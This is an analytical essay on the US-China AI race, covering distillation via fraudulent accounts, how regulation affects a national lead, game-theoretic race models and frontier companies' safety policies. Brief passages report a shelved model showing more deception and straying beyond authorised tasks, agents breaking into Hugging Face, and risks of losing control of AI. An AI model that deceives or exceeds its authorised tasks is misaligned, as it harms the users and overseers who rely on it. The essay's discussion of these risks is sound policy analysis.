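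Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba. According to SCSP, the two disclosures together cover at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

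DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of these exchanges, although its R1 had done more than any other Chinese model to alarm Washington. DeepSeek may have relied on other models, since its earlier V3 repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. Anthropic, which supplied the counts, also has an interest in the matter. It has cited distillation while asking for tighter export controls, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

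An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason China caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Test scores can't settle the disagreement, because a model trained on Claude's outputs and one improved through good engineering could get the same score.

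A better test would be what happens when Chinese developers lose access to American models. One source told The Business Times that GLM-5.5 was late partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. One delayed model is weak evidence, but it suggests that distillation still matters to developers near the frontier.

Distillation is better for following a leader than for overtaking one. It cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that heavy reliance on it could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

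tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into those that China develops itself and those that it gets from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. If the United States slowed down, the capabilities China develops itself would keep improving and the gap between the two countries would shrink, but progress in those it gets from the United States would slow too. Policymakers can't tell from a figure such as seven months which kind they are dealing with.

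### Leads that could last

Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, a process for printing the tiny circuits on advanced chips. Rivals have known for years that both are possible, but matching them also takes specialised factories, enormous investment and skills that engineers learn mainly through practice. Rivals can't get any of these from a published paper or a conversation with a chatbot.

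AI depends both on new training methods, which can spread in months, and on the most advanced chips, which are made with lithography machines that are very hard to copy. A lead in computing power is therefore likely to last longer than a lead in models. Arbel and Tokson accept that chip design, lithography, data centres and electricity may offer a sustainable lead, but they see this as a matter for industrial policy, not a reason to drop safety rules.

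A lead in models might also last if AI begins to improve itself, as proponents of the dominance doctrine expect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls this an "intelligence explosion" and suggests that coding agents may already be producing its early stages.

A four-month lead could become decisive without getting any longer if AI progress sped up. If capability doubled every year, a developer four months ahead of a rival on the same path would have AI about 26% more capable. If capability doubled every month, the leader's AI would be sixteen times as capable. That might be enough to sabotage the rival's work or defend against anything it could build, even though the rival, if left alone, would have reached the same level four months later.

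Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement will be so fast. Returns to research usually diminish, and language models have needed many times more computing power for each further improvement. Even a brilliant AI researcher would need chips and electricity for its experiments. A rival could start its own cycle of self-improvement, perhaps with more power available. Others expect spies to make any advantage brief, since a stolen model would give the thief much of what the leader had gained.

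Arbel and Tokson made this argument in May 2026, and Amodei reports that progress has been faster since the summer. If he is right, diminishing returns have not slowed AI down yet, but that doesn't show that the leaders are extending their lead. Kimi K3's fall from third place to ninth could mean that American developers are pulling away, or only that they released new models before Moonshot did.

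### Is China racing to build AGI?

China's official plans mostly describe a different goal from the one American politicians fear. Its most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It focuses on using AI across industries, most urgently to strengthen the economy and deal with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, goes slightly further by promising to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". But that is a weak commitment, and the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less dramatic than "AGI".

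The heads of several Chinese AI labs want to build AGI, but they have much less money for it than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The Chinese government could narrow the gap by pooling the country's chips in one large project, but Transformer found no concerted move to do so.

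Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing, think AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. People who hold this view have less reason to spend everything on bigger data centres.

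A secret programme wouldn't appear in a published plan, and Liu, who wrote the Transformer article, criticises the race story. But a programme on the American scale would need so many chips and so much power that it would be hard to hide. As late as October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

Senior Chinese officials have begun to describe American AI as a danger. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude and GPT as examples of how AI could make it easier to find security flaws and turn them into weapons. Chen also worried that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system. These warnings about hacking and subversion don't commit China to building superintelligence. ABC News reports that China's top leaders want faster AI development,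 technological self-reliance, control of the risks, and a global framework for governing AI. If those leaders come to see American models mainly as weapons, they will have a stronger reason to race.

China could also reach AGI without a national plan to do so. If an American company builds it and Chinese developers are still four to eight months behind, they will have it within a year, unless a shortage of chips or self-improving AI widens the gap first.

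## Does regulation cost a country its lead?

American AI developers are only months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could lose its lead if rules slowed them enough. Many people conclude that America should not regulate AI until China does. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, disagrees. In *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026), he argues that a country benefits from rules against harms suffered at home, whatever other countries do.

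He starts with air pollution. If smoke from a power plant harms the neighbours, they can sue regardless of whether a Chinese court would hear a similar case. The Clean Air Act follows the same logic on a national scale, since Americans both pay for cleaner plants and breathe the cleaner air.

Greenhouse gases are a harder case because they warm the whole planet, so an American cut achieves less if China keeps emitting. Americans still experience slightly less warming and breathe less of the other pollution from burning fuel. Sunstein also thinks acting first probably encourages other countries to act, though he admits he would need to say a lot more to justify this.

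American courts can already hold AI companies liable for libel or fraud, and it would be odd to suspend those laws until China adopted them. Sunstein favours a federal AI commission that would go somewhat further than existing law, provided that it targets serious domestic risks without stifling desirable innovation or endangering American interests. He concedes quite a lot to his opponents with these conditions. A rule meant to prevent AI cyberattacks, for example, might also hold back the AI that defends against them.

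### Harm from abroad

Sunstein's argument works best for harms such as a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that gives a child dangerous advice. The victims are in America, and American law can apply to any company that sells there, including a Chinese one.

The case for one country regulating alone is weaker for cyberattacks, engineered viruses and AI systems that escape human control than it is for carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, so each cut helps a little. But someone who wants help making a virus needs only one capable model without safeguards, so if American rules make nine of ten capable models safe, the attacker will use the tenth.

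American rules would still do some good here. As long as the most capable models are American, safeguards on them at least make attackers wait until they can get the same help elsewhere. Foreign attackers also use American models. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) reports Anthropic's September disclosure that people in China, Russia, Iran and elsewhere had used Claude for hacking, surveillance and fraud.

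Matt Reardon, a reader who commented on Sunstein's article, objected that the current debate is mostly about rules strong enough to protect humanity from catastrophe. Such rules would restrict the research that might give one country a decisive lead, so a comparison with ordinary pollution does not settle whether to adopt them. That seems right, but it doesn't weaken Sunstein's case for more modest rules. How modest a rule has to be depends on how much it would set a country back, and most of the evidence on that comes from other industries.

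### Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gave people more control over their personal data and allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's annual revenue. Economists have studied it more closely than any other digital law, and some of their results are alarming.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. When the GDPR took effect, more than a third of the apps disappeared, and the rate at which new ones arrived fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as sharply, so the missing apps included some that people would have wanted. The economists estimated that in the long run consumers would lose about 32% of the benefit they got from apps.

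In a 2022 reply, University of Oxford researchers disputed that the GDPR caused the loss of apps from Google's store. Google had begun its first big purge of outdated apps, and in late March 2018, weeks before the GDPR took effect, its store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day. Apple's store, which operated under the same law, had no comparable drop. The original study also lacked a good comparison group, partly because the GDPR applies to any company that handles Europeans' data, which left few apps unaffected.

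Google's purge probably explains many of the disappearances. But Janßen and colleagues also report a survey of 650 German app developers in which one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business. The GDPR seems to have reduced the supply of apps, though by much less than a third.

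Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data, and the effects were largest in the first six months.

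The figure is relative, so it would overstate Europe's loss if some investors moved their money to America. But a relative loss is what matters for a national lead. In a follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU and preferred companies closer to home. Joint investments with European partners made up part of the difference.

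These studies are the best evidence that a digital law can hurt a country's technology companies, but they cover only about a year after the law took effect. The GDPR also applied to almost every business that handled personal data, and many firms were unsure how to comply. A law that makes a handful of frontier developers test their models is much narrower. The GDPR is more like a broad law on how businesses use AI, such as the EU's AI Act, especially if companies have to comply before officials have explained how.

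### Environmental rules and Porter's claim

Economists have studied environmental rules for much longer. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviewed the research and found that strict rules hurt regulated firms, but usually not by much.

Some of the best studies draw on the Clean Air Act, which sets stricter rules for counties that miss federal air quality standards, so economists can compare factories there with factories in counties that meet them. In the largest such study, with 1.2 million observations of factories, Greenstone, List and Syverson found that productivity fell by 4.8% at polluting plants in the stricter counties. Almost all the loss came in the first year. Greenstone separately estimated that these counties lost about 590,000 jobs over fifteen years, 3.4% of the country's manufacturing employment, though some of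 the jobs probably moved to other American counties.

The effects on international trade were smaller. Sato and Dechezleprêtre's own study of 42 countries found that a 10% wider gap in energy prices between two trading partners raised imports by 0.2%. Wages, skills, transport and raw materials generally matter more than environmental rules when companies decide where to produce.

This may not apply to AI, mainly because moving a cement works is expensive, whereas a developer can serve American customers from a data centre abroad. Dechezleprêtre and Sato note that effects tend to be larger when relocation is easier. In New York State, stricter air rules reduced the number of plants moving into a county by nearly 63%. But legislators can remove much of the incentive to move by regulating what companies sell in the country, wherever they are based, as the EU did with the GDPR.

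Michael Porter, a Harvard business professor, and Claas van der Linde were more hopeful. In the 1990s, they argued that good regulation can prompt companies to find better ways of working, which may save more than the rules cost. A factory that must cut its emissions might redesign its process and discover that the new one also uses less fuel. If other countries later adopt similar rules, the factory's owner will already have the technology those rules require.

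Economists distinguish a weak claim, that regulation can spur innovation, from a strong one, that the innovation often more than pays for the regulation. Dechezleprêtre and Sato found good evidence for the weak claim. For example, the EU's carbon market increased innovation in low-carbon technology by 30% among the companies it covered, compared with similar companies outside it. They found little support for the strong claim. Some of the new research also replaced other research. For example, nearly all of carmakers' new work on cleaner cars replaced work on combustion engines.

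*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites this review to argue that rules don't slow AI developers much, and Abiri adds that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". The review supports his claim that the costs are small, but not the suggestion that regulation usually pays for itself.

For AI, the weak version is plausible. A developer that has to test every model has a reason to invent faster and cheaper tests, and perhaps to make models easier to control. Some of its researchers would work on safety instead of capability. The legislators who wrote the rule would probably welcome this shift, but someone who cares only about the race would count it as a loss.

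### Why Europe lags

Critics of technology regulation usually cite Europe as a warning. In 2025 Vance told the EU that it was "late to the race" in AI because of its digital rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). European companies do trail far behind, with less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms, compared with 73% for American companies.

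Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, argues that Europe has deeper problems:

- A company that wants to grow across the EU still faces many separate national markets.
- Investors provide less capital for growing companies.
- Harsh bankruptcy laws discourage people from taking risks.
- The EU does too little to attract skilled immigrants.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, also argues that Europe's stricter digital rules came too late to explain its failure to produce a Google of its own. European rules were fairly light when Google started in 1998 and Facebook in 2004. The EU opened its first antitrust investigation into Google in 2010, and the GDPR took effect in 2018.

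Some dispute that the early rules were equally permissive. The law professor Anupam Chander, whose work Bradford discusses, attributes much of Silicon Valley's success to weak American privacy law and to rules that protected websites from liability for what users posted. Europe had similar protection from 2000, but it also had a data protection directive from 1995.

Bradford makes a good case that digital regulation is not the main cause of Europe's weakness, but she does not show that it does no harm. She acknowledges that the GDPR burdened small companies more than large ones. She also attributes some of the weakness to bankruptcy and immigration rules, which are laws too, so her argument is partly that critics of European regulation blame the wrong regulations.

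Much of this applies to AI. A frontier developer needs billions of dollars, scarce researchers and customers in a large market, and a European developer would struggle to get them even without the AI Act. America has all three, so copying a European testing rule would not give it Europe's other problems. However, Bradford has little direct evidence on AI because she wrote before the AI Act took effect.

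### China regulates too

China already has binding AI rules, which people overlook when they argue for waiting until it acts. It issued its first major set in 2021, for the algorithms that recommend videos, news and products. Companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion must register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

In August 2023 China added rules for generative AI. Before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register the service. Under a technical standard from 2024, the company must ask the model at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so a company can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses everything.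 By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. They must put a visible or audible notice on much of this material and a hidden marker in the file's data, so that platforms can recognise it.

These rules have delayed products. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, when regulators granted the first approvals. The government also limited the burden on developers by softening its draft, which would have required training data to be accurate, and by exempting research and services not available to the public in China. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model, use it internally and offer it abroad without first passing the assessment.

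Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier under these rules, so regulation does not automatically make a country fall far behind. They might have been closer without the rules, although their shortage of chips is a more obvious handicap. China's example is also weak evidence of how much the rules that American safety advocates want would slow developers, because the Chinese assessment is largely about content, including political content, and concentrates less on whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Chinese companies have to answer to a regulator, but partly for failing to censor.

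Xi Jinping called for strong regulation and oversight at the World AI Conference in 2026, so Chinese developers should expect to face rules. American legislators who want to match the burden China places on developers would have to add federal requirements.

### A team's salaries and a month's delay

Rules can cost a developer money or time. A made-up example shows how different these costs are. Assume that:

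- a frontier developer spends $20 billion a year;
- a new law makes it employ 100 more people at $400,000 each and pay outside auditors $10 million, for a total of $50 million a year;
- the developer takes this money from research, and its progress is proportional to its spending;
- the law also makes it wait a month for test results before it can use or release a new model.

The $50 million is 0.25% of the budget. On these assumptions, the developer loses a little under one day of progress a year. If the estimate for the AI law were ten times too low, it would lose about nine days. For comparison, the average American factory spent 0.4% of its turnover on environmental compliance in 2005, and America's 500 largest companies spent an average of about $16 million each preparing for the GDPR.

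The month's wait causes a thirty-day delay, over thirty times as long as the delay from the compliance team. The next table compares both delays with leads of four and eight months, which are within the range of recent estimates.

| Cost to the developer | Share of a four-month lead | Share of an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance team and auditors, for one year | Under 1% | Under 1% |
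| One month's delay | 25% | 12.5% |
| A month's delay for each of two models a year, if the delays add up | 50% | 25% |

How much of a lead testing takes away therefore depends on whether the delays add up. If the developer trains its next model while it tests the current one, every release comes a month late, but the developer never falls more than that one month behind. If testing also delays the next model, a developer that releases two models a year would lose a four-month lead in two years.

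A month's delay would also matter more if AI began to improve itself quickly. If capability doubled every month, that delay would halve the leader's advantage over its rival.

The assumption about waiting is deliberately harsh. A law could let the developer use the model for its own research during the tests, so that only customers would wait. That would protect the lead, but it would do nothing about accidents or theft inside the company. A required test might also add no delay if it ran alongside the tests developers already do.

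Regulation that delays an American model may also slow Chinese developers, who can't train on the model's answers until it is available. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China* compares America to a speedboat and China to the water skier behind it, who has to slow down when the boat does. The comparison goes too far, since Chinese developers also make progress on their own, but a month's delay in America would probably narrow the gap by less than a month.

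Legislators who want to protect the lead should therefore worry less about paperwork than about delays. Requiring developers to get approval before release could cause long delays, particularly if the regulator has too few staff and no deadline for deciding.

### Fifty sets of rules

The same $50 million would be a quarter of the budget of a developer that spent $200 million a year. Small firms therefore have a stronger complaint about cost than large ones, and much of that complaint is about differences between state laws.

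Suppose a company with $4 million in revenue sells hiring software in ten states. If each state has its own rules and a lawyer charges $20,000 to check the product against each set, the company pays $200,000, or 5% of its revenue, before it makes any changes to the product. The same bill would be a tiny share of a large competitor's revenue. The smaller company might reasonably decide to sell in only three or four states, as some app developers withdrew products after the GDPR.

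Supporters of state regulation reply that recent state laws on frontier AI exempt small firms. California's SB 53 applies most of its requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's RAISE Act also targets large developers. The complaint about small firms is therefore a poor argument against these two laws, though the large companies they cover have often used it.

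The reply doesn't cover every state law. Small companies are more likely to use AI or build products on someone else's model than to train a frontier model, so rules on hiring, lending or chatbots for children may apply to them. Larger companies may also pass on some of their duties through contracts. Legislators can reduce the burden with exemptions, standard forms or supervised testing programmes like those in the EU's AI Act, which let companies try out a product with a regulator's help before selling it.

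Still, small firms have an interest in uniform rules. According to Bradford, the European Commission used the same reasoning to argue for regulation. It defended the AI Act on the grounds that the alternative, a different law in each member state, would have cost companies more. A single American law could spare the hiring company nine of its ten legal bills, even if that law was as strict as the strictest state's. The 2025 moratorium would have spared it the bills by blocking the state laws without replacing them with a national one.

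## Does racing make AI less safe?

Most safety rules take developers little time to follow, but developers also decide for themselves how carefully to test their AI models, and a close rival gives them a reason to be less careful. This matters for Abiri's third premise, that reaching AGI first adds more security than lightly regulated development takes away. No race to AGI has finished, so much of the evidence comes from mathematical models.

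### Two teams and one finish line

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI, and many later models build on it. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

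Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. Each team's safety level is its chance of success if it wins the race. The second team values its own success at 1 and the leader's at 1 − e. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Overtaking is better for the second team than letting the leader win when s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore D/e, up to a maximum of 1.

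With a lead of D = 0.3 and enmity of e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise s to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The second team could still win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, but it has no reason to, because a 30% chance of a success worth 1 is no better than a 60% chance of a rival's success worth 0.5.

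| Leader's advantage (D) | Chance of disaster at e = 1 | At e = 0.5 | At e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

This gives some support to people who want America well ahead, since a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. But halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. A government could also widen its lead in a way that makes its rival more hostile, as export controls might. If the lead D rose from 0.3 to 0.45 while the enmity e rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the chance of disaster would stay at 40%.

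Adding teams usually increases the danger because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. When capabilities vary randomly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. But adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capabilities, if capability matters enough. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

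None of these percentages is a forecast. The model makes the extreme assumption that a team that takes no precautions always causes a disaster. Nobody can convert a lead of several months into a value of D. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although in practice a test may catch a fault that would have driven customers away. It counts only the winner's safety, but a real company that came second could still release something dangerous. Teams in the model choose their safety level once, so they can't respond to what a rival does.

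### When disaster is worse than defeat

In the 2013 model, the most hostile team considers a rival's victory and a disaster equally bad. Most people would probably prefer losing a race to human extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for this preference. In its model, two states each decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −C, and when the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0.

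Their formulas give three results for evenly matched states, if the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

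A government should therefore pause if it thinks catastrophe would be twice as bad as victory would be good, and if it trusts its rival to pause too.

The results change when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and C is 3. The leader then prefers to pause even if its rival races. The rival races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The risk of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced.

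So self-interest doesn't always favour racing, but it is less clear that governments see it this way. Roussel and colleagues infer growing concern from opinion polls, the international AI safety summits and Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump has since revoked. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence until it is safe.

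*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also found that the state in second place can be the main danger. If that state is far behind, or only moderately hostile, it doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If it is very hostile and fairly close, it gambles on an unsafe version, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In a close race between bitter rivals, widening the lead could therefore increase the danger before reducing it. A Chinese developer four to eight months behind could be close enough to gamble or too far behind to do so, and the model doesn't show which.

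### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues reached the surprising conclusion that disaster is more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. In their model, with two teams at maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either capability and 67% if both teams know both.

Later work weakens this conclusion. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out that two states might learn that they are far apart in the race and relax, or that they are close and drastically cut safety. They find that public information is less risky than private information, except when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

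Information about rivals' progress can also help competitors show restraint if they can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk losing all their future profits. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, the firms slow down out of self-interest when it is high, and either outcome is possible in between. A firm that can hide its progress is more tempted to race, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

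In their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping is permanent, and a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. If trust is low enough, both firms keep going until disaster is certain. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that can quickly see its rival stop may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. But if news of a stop travels too slowly, the firms may never stop.

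Judging by these models, companies could restrain themselves without a regulator if they believed the danger was great and could see what their rivals were doing. But profit-seeking firms have less reason to worry about harm to everyone else. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to show how much this matters. A catastrophe would destroy every company's prospects, but each company counts only its own loss when deciding how fast to go. Each also hopes to take business from the others by arriving first.

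In Gan's main example, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. One company slowing down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, would still leave a 54% chance of catastrophe if they kept racing.

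The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group, so we can't use Gan's example to estimate how dangerous the real race is. In this model, extra time reduces the danger because researchers keep learning how to make AI safer, and the case for slowing down depends on that learning. If they learned nothing, a slower pace could increase the danger by leaving people exposed to risky systems for longer.

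### What companies have done

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor agreed to one. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that such an agreement was very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange as a sign that each company would slow down only if the others did.

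Some companies have written this reasoning into their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

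Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, which makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on the least careful frontier company. If every developer adopted such a clause, one careless release could lower standards everywhere, though the conditions should keep the other developers' standards from falling quite as far. The clause only permits OpenAI to weaken its safeguards and isn't evidence that it has done so. OpenAI has since described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

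Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up. The revision dropped that unilateral commitment and separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This may be right, but each team in the 2013 model keeps racing for the same reason.

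Competition has also led companies to declare internal emergencies. Google's managers declared a "code red" after ChatGPT came out in 2022. Altman declared one at OpenAI in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, and told staff to put off advertising and other projects so they could improve ChatGPT. A rival's release can therefore change a company's priorities within weeks, but these episodes aren't evidence that anyone skipped a safety test. The work OpenAI is known to have postponed was mostly commercial.

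OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported in September 2026, suggests that competition does not always override safety. The company had planned to release the model in October, but its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The timing was bad commercially, since Google took first place in the rankings that October.

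OpenAI may have had several reasons for the delay. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so another incident would have been especially damaging. Businesses are unlikely to want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so safety and commercial interest may have favoured the same decision. That is less likely when the people at risk aren't customers. The delay was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

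A single case like this disproves the claim that competition always overrides caution. The policy changes show that companies consider their rivals when deciding how careful to be. But we can't work out how much racing reduces safety overall from a handful of public decisions. A company may cut testing from a month to a week without leaving a public trace, and we don't know what it would have done without competitors. Better evidence would be a record of how long each developer tested each model, which researchers could compare with rivals' release dates.

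### Three dangers for governments

A government can make competing companies follow the same safety rules, but no authority can do the same for the United States and China. This makes the security dilemma hard to escape. Americans may see Anthropic's Mythos as a tool for fixing their own software, but Chinese officials can see it could also find flaws in Chinese software. If China responds by building a similar model, Americans have more reason to fear China and to speed up.

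Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung apply this problem to superintelligence in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They think a race would expose the United States to three dangers.

One risk of racing is that China could overtake America. America might provoke a rival that isn't yet trying to reach superintelligence, and then lose to it.

The second danger is war. Because a rival's AI is so hard to measure, both sides could enter a war expecting to win. One side might also not know that the other had already broken into its systems. Faster automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country that felt it was falling behind might automate part of its decision to launch nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union did with its "dead hand" system.

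A government might also attack to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear-armed country bombing another's data centres over apparently harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A race would also increase tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

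The third danger is that people lose control of AI altogether. A race would leave less time for alignment research and encourage governments to keep their work secret. If several countries could build superintelligence and disagreed about whether it was safe, the least cautious would decide for everyone. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such surveys are weak evidence of what will happen, but they show that the fear is common among people who work on the technology.

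Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that speed could undermine even a well-funded safety programme. Much safety research consists of tests that warn developers when a model is becoming dangerous, and a warning is little use if the developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation before a more capable one replaces it. Non-technical work, such as writing laws, calming a rivalry or keeping AI away from criminals, takes time too, and better models may not speed it up much.

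They then use rough scores to compare a country's options. Only the order of the scores matters.

| What the two countries do | Score in the usual argument for racing | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting that the winner would dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| We race and they hold back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| We hold back and they race | 0 | 0 | 0 |

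In the first column of scores, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the last column, a country that expects its rival to hold back gains nothing by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing never scores worse than holding back, and it scores better if the rival races. A government even slightly unsure that its rival would hold back would therefore race, if it assumed that its own choice would not affect the rival's.

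They reply that the rival's choice isn't fixed. A country that races makes its rival more likely to race, so it may be choosing between scores of 3 and 1. They also admit that extinction could be worse than domination by a rival, in which case the scores for a race should be even lower. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on how the rival would respond to restraint and how likely a race is to end in extinction, neither of which can be determined from the scores.

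### Deterrence or a clear lead

Some strategists think threats could prevent a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one country tried to build superintelligence, a rival would sabotage the project, first secretly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by striking data centres, so neither would have much reason to race. Only months earlier, Wang had declared that America must win the AI war, yet the three warn that officials who fear falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

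Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the proposal seriously because it could buy time for safety research, but they doubt it would last. Chips and algorithms would keep improving, so a country would eventually need only small facilities, which are harder to find. If developers learned to defend themselves against hackers and saboteurs, missiles might be the only threat left. One side could then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a forbidden model was inside. They can't say whether this would be more likely to cause a nuclear war than a race would.

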